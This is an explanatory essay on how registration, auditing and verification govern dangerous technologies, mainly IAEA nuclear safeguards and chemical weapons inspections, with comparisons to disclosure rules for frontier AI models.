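# Registration, auditing and verification as ways to govern powerful technologies

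## What makes a disclosure checkable

Governments use registration, auditing and verification to oversee technologies that other people own and run. Operators of nuclear plants, chemical works and drug trials must register them, report what happens there and, under stricter rules, let someone else check. Inspectors have worked this way with nuclear material for decades. More recently, legislators have placed similar duties on the makers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised California to "trust but verify" by having AI companies publish information about their systems and by building ways to check their safety claims independently. Whether anyone can check those claims depends on what the companies disclose and what others can compare it with.

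An entry in a nuclear fuel inventory is a simple example of a checkable disclosure. British operators list the nuclear material at their sites on a form called the *Physical Inventory Listing* and send it to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. A line for a batch of new reactor fuel rods, which are thin metal tubes packed with uranium pellets, would carry the codes L for low-enriched uranium, ER for rods or pins, S for a discrete fuel unit and F for fresh material. The operator also enters the number of rods, the weight of the uranium in grams and the weight of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors split for energy. Further codes show where the material is and whether the weight was measured or estimated.

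Members of the public learn nothing from this line, since the form goes to the regulator, and someone who obtained a copy would learn only what the operator claims to hold. An inspector with a right of entry could check that claim by going to the store, counting the rods and measuring the uranium. Rods usually reach a reactor bundled into assemblies, and under a standard from ISO (2019), the international standards body, each assembly carries an identification code throughout its lifetime, so the inspector can match it to a record. The entry is useful because it makes a narrow claim, that twelve rods of a stated weight are in a stated place, which the inspector can confirm or refute. If the operator had only to confirm that it handles its fuel responsibly, the inspector would have no specific claim to compare with the contents of the store.

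### From registration to verification

Registration is a duty to enter oneself, a product or an activity in an official record, often before starting. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), the European Commission's rules for nuclear operators in the EU, requires the operator of a new plant to send in a preliminary description as soon as it has defined the main design options. The authority then knows that the plant is coming and who is responsible for it, but not yet what it will hold.

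A declaration is a regulated party's statement of what it holds or does, which others may then check. The operator's statement about fuel rods is a declaration, and so far nobody else has confirmed it.

In an audit, someone other than the regulated party examines whether its claims are true or its duties met. The *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, describes this work. Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with its operating records, and the plant's records with what the state has reported. They may find a shipment that appears in one set of books and not in another, but an operator who falsified every document consistently would still pass.

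Verification means gathering evidence that a declaration is true from sources the declaring party does not control. At a nuclear plant, inspectors measure the material themselves and compare the result with the plant's records. They need the records because a measurement of what is there proves little without a settled figure for what should be there. In practice, auditing and verification overlap. An accountant auditing a client is also verifying when asking the bank directly for the balance instead of relying on the statement the client hands over.

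### Transparency that satisfies a rule

Governments tend to call all of this transparency. In *Varieties of Transparency* (2006), David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting, distinguished, among other things, between nominal and effective transparency. As Heald (2022) restates it in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, transparency is nominal when a disclosure appears to comply with laws and standards but obstacles to understanding keep it from reaching its audience. Effective transparency requires an audience that can get the information, understand it and use it.

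Heald expects organisations' transparency scores and their readers' knowledge to rise together at first and then diverge. Organisations learn what the rules reward and become skilled at reporting in approved ways, so their scores keep rising while their readers end up knowing less. He calls this gap a "transparency illusion" and gives British public finance as an example. Britain's fiscal reporting scores highly on international indices. Yet for more than 25 years the Treasury said it favoured public–private partnerships, in which companies finance and run public facilities, because they gave better value for money, and denied that the reason was to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet. In May 2018 John Manzoni, the chief executive of the civil service, told a parliamentary committee that keeping the liabilities off the balance sheet was the key motivation.

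Publishing too much information can leave readers as uninformed as publishing none, and Heald warns that governments may overload readers on purpose to disable a transparency law. He also distinguishes an organisation's procedures from its operations. British universities publish extensive rules for marking examinations, but not the marks that each examiner gave each script, so readers know how marking should be done but cannot check whether it was done that way. Similarly, a company can publish a safety policy without giving readers any way to check whether it follows that policy.

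Heald's distinction depends on whether people can use the information, but a disclosure can be clear, widely read and false. Dangerous technologies therefore need a broader distinction. In this broader sense, nominal transparency is disclosure that satisfies a rule but gives outsiders no way to tell whether it is true. Verifiable transparency is disclosure that outsiders can test, so that a false or missing entry has a real chance of being discovered. The length of a disclosure matters little, since an inspector can verify the single line about fuel rods but may not be able to verify a hundred pages of principles.

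### Correct entries and complete lists

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which every entry is true, and a complete one, which leaves out nothing that should be in it.

Checking that a list is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, because the inspector knows which items to examine. Suppose a company lists 1,000 items and 50 of the entries are false. An inspector who checks 60 entries at random has a better than 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Now suppose that all 1,000 entries are true, but the company has left 50 other items off the list. The inspector could check every entry and find nothing wrong, because the evidence of the missing items is somewhere else and the inspector doesn't know where.

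Evidence of an omission therefore has to come from outside the list. A supplier may have a record of a sale that the buyer never declared, a factory may leave chemical traces downwind, or an employee may talk. Some of these routes depend on luck. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq kept hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. Outsiders learned of them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

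No search can prove that nothing is missing, so the IAEA promises "credible" rather than absolute assurance that a state's declaration is complete. It holds that this assurance comes from its own ability to detect what the state did not declare. This demands much more than checking declared material, as the agency's results for 2024 show. In 137 countries it had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and an additional one that widens its access to information and places. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61 it could conclude this only of the declared material, because its work on undeclared material was still going on.

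### When cheating does not pay

Detection matters mostly for its effect on people who have not cheated yet. The simplest model of that effect has three quantities. A company would gain G by making a false declaration or leaving something out. The authorities would catch and punish it with probability p, and the punishment would cost it F. If the company keeps its gain either way, it can expect to come out ahead by G − p × F. Cheating does not pay when

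p × F ≥ G.

If a fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is one in four, the expected penalty is $250,000, so the fine deters only violations worth less than that. Deterring a company that stood to make $10 million would take a $40 million fine at the same odds. If the authorities also confiscate the gain whenever they catch someone, the condition for deterrence eases to p × F ≥ (1 − p) × G, where p is the chance of detection, F is the fine and G is the gain. The $1 million fine then deters violations worth up to about $333,000.

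The probability p is the product of several others. Inspectors who visit half of all sites and spot half of the violations there have a 25% chance of catching any given violation. But p is 25% only if every violation they spot leads to a fine. If one in five does, p drops to 5%, and the same fine deters gains of no more than $50,000. A law with a high maximum penalty can therefore deter very little. Omissions are the hardest to deter, because if the chance of finding an unlisted item is one in a thousand, the penalty would have to be a thousand times the gain, which few companies could pay and few courts would impose.

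The model leaves a lot out. A company that loses its customers' trust, its insurance or its access to a market may suffer far more than the fine, so the true F is often larger than the one in the statute. The model also doesn't fit honest error, because someone who miscounts by accident isn't weighing a gain against a penalty. A heavier fine reduces such errors only if it leads the company to keep better records, and it may instead lead the company to disclose less wherever the law leaves a choice. The inequality also counts only what the cheater gains, while the harm to everyone else may be many times greater and may occur before any punishment. For this reason the IAEA stresses the risk of early detection. It also calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", and hardly anyone knows the value of p outside textbook examples. The formula is still useful for finding the weak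 point in a scheme, because even a large F deters little when p is close to zero.

Coe and Vaynman, both political scientists, work out a fuller version for two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. A deal to refrain from arming can hold without inspectors only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the other state can withdraw as a punishment. W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it would get under punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts the future. The formula has the familiar structure, with the square bracket replacing p, S replacing F and the right-hand side replacing G.

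If λ is 0.1, the bracket is 0.55 when τ is 0.5 and 0.91 when τ is 0.9. The bracket includes λ because Coe and Vaynman assume that everybody knows about new weapons as soon as they exist. That is plausible for a fleet of warships but less so for an unregistered drug trial or piece of software, which might succeed and stay hidden. In that case, deterrence depends only on τ.

### Checking against secrecy

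Letting inspectors see more makes violations easier to detect, which reassures the inspecting side, but it can also endanger the side being inspected. Coe and Vaynman argue that most arms control fails because of this tradeoff. An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out, how well its troops are equipped and how one might attack it.

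In their model, this sets a minimum and a maximum level of openness. Monitoring must be close enough that cheating would probably be detected, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works and the states go on arming, even though both would be better off with an agreement. Without the maximum, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state loses nothing by allowing as much inspection as the deal requires.

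The conflict between inspection and secrecy depends on what inspectors are looking for and what is near it. The plants that produce material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow, and their work is hard to disguise. Building a weapon from that material is a much smaller job. A state could do it quickly at any of many military bases and pass it off as testing of ordinary explosives. To rule that out, inspectors would need access to far more places, most of them full of unrelated secrets. Inspecting a civilian-run site in a country with a free press risks exposing much less.

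In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute this apparent sign of guilt to the regime's belief that the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France would accept no general limits on arms without them. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which their spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

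The arms races of these periods account for about 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. Some very large failures therefore involved the conflict between checking and secrecy, though the figure does not measure how much of the spending safer inspection would have prevented.

Companies also have secrets, and the Euratom regulation requires the European Commission to make every effort to protect the commercial and technological ones it learns. The conflict is usually milder than between hostile states, because a regulator does not want to take over the firm's business. The firm fears that the information will reach a competitor. Confidential inspection removes much of that fear, but the public cannot see the evidence and has to rely on the inspector's word.

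### Questions for any register

For AI, legislators have had to define what can be registered. The US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total number of operations is called training compute, and in California it includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original run, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

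An entry for such a model is much harder to check than the line about fuel rods. The finished model is a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy, and no instrument can measure from the file how many operations went into making it. Those operations took place in a data centre, and the company that ran them keeps most of the records. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on this count "often imperfect but necessary", and recommend that lawmakers prepare to revise or replace them.

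Fuel rods and AI models have little else in common, but four questions bring out how far outsiders can rely on a record of either, or of anything else that a government asks people to register:

1. What must the regulated party declare, and is it specific enough to be wrong?
2. Who can check the declaration, and what evidence can they get that the declaring party does not control?
3. How would an omission surface, if the only list is the one from which the item is missing?
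4. What follows a violation, and how likely is it to follow?

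## Nuclear material: declarations checked by inspectors

The IAEA uses a system of checks called safeguards to establish that countries have not moved civilian nuclear material into weapons. States make precise declarations, which inspectors can check by measurement. Finding what a state has left out is harder, and so is punishing it for cheating or for shutting inspectors out.

The legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In its statement for 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with such an agreement in force. Its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field that year, at over 1,300 facilities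 (IAEA, 2025).

### Keeping accounts of plutonium and uranium

A state first declares the design of each nuclear plant and then reports on the material inside. The operator records everything that enters and leaves, and about once a year counts the whole stock. The books should then balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If the count comes to 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. That doesn't prove theft, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error.

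At a power reactor the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, so nothing should be missing. The accounts are much less exact at a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The IAEA expects a measurement error (one standard deviation) of about 1% of the plutonium that passes through. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors could not detect the loss of one bomb's worth from the annual accounts alone. The agency therefore balances the accounts more often there, installs its own instruments in the process lines and keeps inspectors on site.

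### One bomb's worth, and how soon to notice

Inspectors need to know how large a loss they are trying to detect. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium, but for uranium it depends on the share of uranium-235. That share is 0.7% in natural uranium, and enrichment plants raise it. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched when the share is 20% or more.

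The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb and sets a target time for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
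| Highly enriched uranium in pure compounds | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These conversion times assume that the secret workshops already exist, that engineers have practised with substitute materials, and that every other component of the bomb is ready, according to the IAEA definitions quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Even so, the targets look lenient for the most dangerous materials, because a state with plutonium metal could in theory finish its bomb parts between two monthly inspections.

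The quantities are also open to criticism. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The 8 kg figure allows for losses in manufacture, but a state with a more advanced design could use less. Inspectors can still plan around such a threshold, and proposals to inspect AI computing in a similar way would need an equivalent.

### How many items to check

Measuring every container in a large store would take too long, so inspectors check a random sample. Suppose that N items are on the list and the operator has emptied or falsified D of them. If the inspectors check n items, any one falsified item escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. The inspectors decide what chance of missing all of them they will accept, call it β, and solve for n:

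n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

Take a store with 100 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each. A state that wanted a significant quantity would have to empty four of them, so D is 4. If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all four, then

n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 100 × (1 − 0.562) = 43.8,

and they have to check 44 containers. The formula is an approximation, but a good one here. An exact calculation gives a 9.4% chance of missing all four with 44 checks and slightly more than 10% with 43.

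The number of checks needed depends heavily on how much each container holds. If each held 8 kg, one would be enough for a bomb, and the inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100. If each held half a kilogram, a thief would have to empty 16 to get that much, and the inspectors would need to check only 14.

A careful thief might leave every container in place and take 4% from each, which also yields 8 kg. Every container in the sample would then be short, but only an accurate instrument would detect the shortfall. Inspectors therefore test many items quickly with portable radiation detectors, weigh and measure fewer items more precisely, and send a few small samples to a laboratory. They also choose the items themselves, after the operator has handed over the list, because otherwise the operator could make sure that those items were sound.

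### Seals, cameras and swabs

Once inspectors have measured a container, they can close it with a seal to avoid measuring it again at every visit. In one long-used type, the ends of a wire meet inside a small metal cap, and the agency photographs the fine scratches on the inside of the cap before use. On a later visit, an inspector removes the seal and a laboratory compares the scratches with the photograph. Someone could cut the wire, but would find it very difficult to replace the cap with an identical one.

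Cameras cover places where people have to move material, such as the pools where reactors keep used fuel. They record at set intervals and sign each image digitally, so inspectors can tell if someone has altered or deleted one. If the seals are intact and the set of images is unbroken, the agency has what it calls "continuity of knowledge", and the earlier measurement still holds.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse single particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a particle indicates how the material was made. In January 2023 inspectors took samples at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60%. Some particles were uranium enriched to 83.7%. Iran attributed this to unintended fluctuations in the process, and the agency later decided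 it had no further questions. A swab can show that a declaration is inaccurate, but inspectors may still need the state's help to find out why.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme that it left out of its declarations. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found the reactor fuel where Iraq said it was. But they went only to the few buildings with declared material, while Iraqi scientists worked on the weapons programme elsewhere in the same complex.

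After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose all its nuclear work and gave the IAEA far wider access than a normal safeguards agreement does. In June 1991 inspectors at a military site near Falluja photographed trucks leaving with large pieces of equipment, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The trucks carried parts for electromagnetic separators, which use huge magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used the method for its first bombs, and few people expected anyone to revive it. In July Iraq admitted to several enrichment programmes.

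Iraq had correctly declared the fuel that inspectors checked, but its declaration as a whole was far from complete. The inspected fuel was also at greater risk of diversion than the record suggested. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a single bomb. The war stopped the work before Iraq had diverted the fuel, and the agency learned of the plan only in 1995.

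The IAEA already had the formal power to demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had little information about where to look, and its routine work concentrated on declared material. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace how the safeguards system evolved and treat safeguards before 1991 as a separate stage.

### Looking beyond the declared sites

The main legal response was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997. A state that adopts it has to declare its uranium mines, its research into the nuclear fuel cycle, its factories that make enrichment equipment, and its exports of such equipment, as well as its nuclear material. It also has to describe every building on a nuclear site, including those that contain no nuclear material, a requirement that would have covered much of Tuwaitha.

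The extra declarations give inspectors more facts to compare. If one state reports exporting special pumps and the buyer has declared no plant that could use them, the agency has a reason to ask what they are for. The protocol also allows visits beyond the usual inspection points, generally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when inspectors are already on the site. A state may cover equipment or restrict a route to protect secrets if inspectors can still answer the question behind the visit.

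As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive agreements.

For a state without the protocol, the agency can normally conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. For a state with the protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material did, once it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. This "broader conclusion" takes years of work, and the agency reviews it annually. For 2024, the IAEA reached it for Morocco for the first time. A state with this conclusion may be inspected less, because the agency may accept longer detection times where it has ruled out undeclared activity.

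Adopting the protocol is voluntary, which limits what the figures can prove. States with nothing to hide gain from joining, while a government planning secret work has a strong reason to stay out. But refusing is lawful, and a government may refuse because it dislikes intrusive visits, so other states can't treat a refusal as proof of secret work.

### Iran after the bombing

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally for a time but stopped in February 2021. It also stopped following a rule that requires states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Under the older version of the rule, a state could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors still visited declared plants but lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the fast-spinning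 machines that enrich uranium.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The agency holds that a state's own law cannot suspend a safeguards agreement. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to a statement to the Board by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general (IAEA, 2025). They had not returned to the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its work in Iran. Its inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September.

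The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Grossi dated 4 June, contains the last detailed figures. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the bombing began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material and estimated the remaining 8 kg, partly from the plants' operating records.

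At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* likewise reports that, by an IAEA yardstick, the stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen this stock for 17 months.

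The agency learns little from a declaration if inspectors cannot visit the site. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to go there the next day. The bombing began that morning and they never went. The plant is on the agency's list of 22 declared facilities in Iran. Yet the agency still "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026 quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

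Early in 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite photographs of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Such photographs are useful evidence because Iran does not control them, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

### Why lost records are hard to restore

If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh the uranium they found but would have much more trouble explaining a shortfall. Iran stored most of the material as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated and reacts with moisture in the air. Some of it may have leaked from damaged cylinders, some may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved some elsewhere. Inspectors would have no seals or camera records from the period they were away, so they would have to rely heavily on Iran's account of what happened.

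About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. Recovering 90% of the stock would be a good result for inspectors after a bombing campaign, but the missing 10% could still be enough for a bomb.

Centrifuges pose a worse problem, because inspectors lost the ability to monitor their production more than four years before the bombing. The agency at least has a starting figure for uranium, but it has no reliable total for the centrifuges Iran built after February 2021. It could count every centrifuge Iran presented and still not know how many others there were. It would have to work out the total from purchases of special steel and carbon fibre, factory records and interviews. A state hiding centrifuges could falsify the records, coach the people being interviewed and fit a few hundred machines into an ordinary industrial building.

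Iran argues that it cannot safely admit inspectors. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran citing "persistent, explicit, and public threats" of further attacks by the US president. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency keep what it learns confidential. The worry has some basis, since an inspector's report on where uranium survived would also be a list of targets. This is an unusually acute case of the conflict between checking and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. But the same secrecy would protect a government building a weapon, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without access.

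In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Grossi expected access under an interim deal between Iran and the United States, while Tehran said that inspectors could come only after a final deal. In the November report Grossi proposed "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back.

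For now, the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, according to the November report quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency has not accused Iran of doing so. Safeguards in Iran no longer give other states the evidence they are supposed to provide to help them decide whether to worry.

### From the Board to the Security Council

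The IAEA cannot fine or sanction a state. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto those sanctions, and these are the same five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

In Iran's case, the process began when inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025, after years of unsatisfactory answers, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted to do so by 23 to three, with eight abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that new sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

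Iran's foreign ministry blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks help to explain why inspectors have been shut out since, but not the original finding, which the Board made the day before the attacks began.

An earlier referral had more effect. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear work and then passed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council suspended the sanctions under a 2015 nuclear deal. They returned in September 2025 through a "snapback" procedure, which the deal's drafters had designed so that no permanent member could veto it.

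On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate of the expert panel that monitored whether states obeyed the sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the extension, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the restored sanctions had no legal basis, because the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025. France replied that the snapback had legally restored them before that date. The veto left the referral in place, but it removed a body that could have documented violations.

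In the simple model of deterrence, punishment has to be likely as well as severe. Inspectors had detected Iran's undeclared uranium, but the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council seven years after the first failures it cited, and the Council's members then disagreed about whether the sanctions existed. A state with an ally among the permanent members can expect a lower penalty than it would under the rules alone. Military attack is another possible penalty and a far more severe one, but in Iran it also left inspectors knowing much less about the nuclear programme.

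### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let in inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and measured the americium in the plutonium. Americium builds up at a known rate as one plutonium isotope decays, so its share indicates when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several operations over several years, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared, although nobody could say how much more.

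In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme.

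That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

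Inspectors found the false declaration within months, using a few samples and the known rate of radioactive decay, but North Korea still had more than a decade to build a bomb. IAEA staff last worked in the country in April 2009. One of the agency's aims, according to its *Safeguards in 2025*, is to "maintain enhanced readiness to return" if North Korea asks.

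## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors and one without

Many of the ingredients and machines for making chemical and biological weapons also have civilian uses. Two treaties ban the weapons but allow industry, medicine and research to use the same materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and does not legally require its members to declare what their laboratories do.

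### What chemical plants declare

The chemical treaty bans any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon. The ban covers chlorine, which water companies use as a disinfectant, as well as the nerve agent sarin, which has almost no peaceful use. Inspectors could not visit every plant that handles something toxic, so the treaty lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. It also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because their equipment could be suitable for making weapons.

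| Group | Example | Yearly amount of the example that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and an ingredient of mustard gas | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3: made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, a raw material for plastics and a First World War gas | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone, a solvent | 200 tonnes |

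Companies report to their own government, which sends the OPCW one declaration about the past year and another about the year ahead. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and in April reported on its research into protection against chemical weapons.

Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 plant. They compare the plant's declaration with its production records and equipment, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may also take samples. A full analysis could reveal a company's recipes, so inspectors can run their instruments with software that recognises only the chemicals relevant to the treaty.

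By the end of August 2025, the inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). That is about 170 a year. They had also carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons. States had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

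These totals cover only what states declared. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. The treaty's members did not add Novichoks to the schedules until 2019.

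### The inspection that nobody has requested

A government that suspects another member of hiding chemical weapons can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that country, and the suspected state cannot refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and only if three-quarters of its 41 member states vote against it within 12 hours.

The accusing state must name the site, and the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. The accused state could drive drums of nerve agent away in those four and a half days, so inspectors can monitor the exits and check departing vehicles while they wait. Chemical traces on floors and in pipes are also hard to remove that quickly. Inside the site, the host may cover sensitive equipment and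 let the team pick rooms at random instead of showing every room.

The treaty's negotiators expected routine inspections to cover declared plants and challenge inspections to deter cheating elsewhere. But by October 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW holds exercises to stay ready for one.

Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. Naming a building can reveal how a government learned about it, and the government may lose an informant as a result. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state looks innocent even if it moved the material before they arrived, and the Council can make the accuser pay for the inspection if the request was abusive. The accused may also retaliate by demanding access to one of the accuser's own military sites. Private talks and public accusations carry less risk. The United States repeatedly accused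 Iran of violations in the treaty's first years without requesting an inspection. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which poison the attackers had used, but did not demand access to a site in Russia.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that in April 2018 the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. An inspection would have had a firmer basis in international law, but access might have been slow. An OPCW fact-finding team arrived in Damascus the week of the bombing with the Syrian government's consent and still needed seven days to reach the scene of the attack.

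The power to request a challenge inspection may deter some cheating even though nobody has used it, because no government can be sure that its rivals never will. But the longer it goes unused, the more hostile the first request would look.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes. A few weeks earlier, rockets filled with sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away in 2014. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified that all the declared chemicals had been destroyed. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

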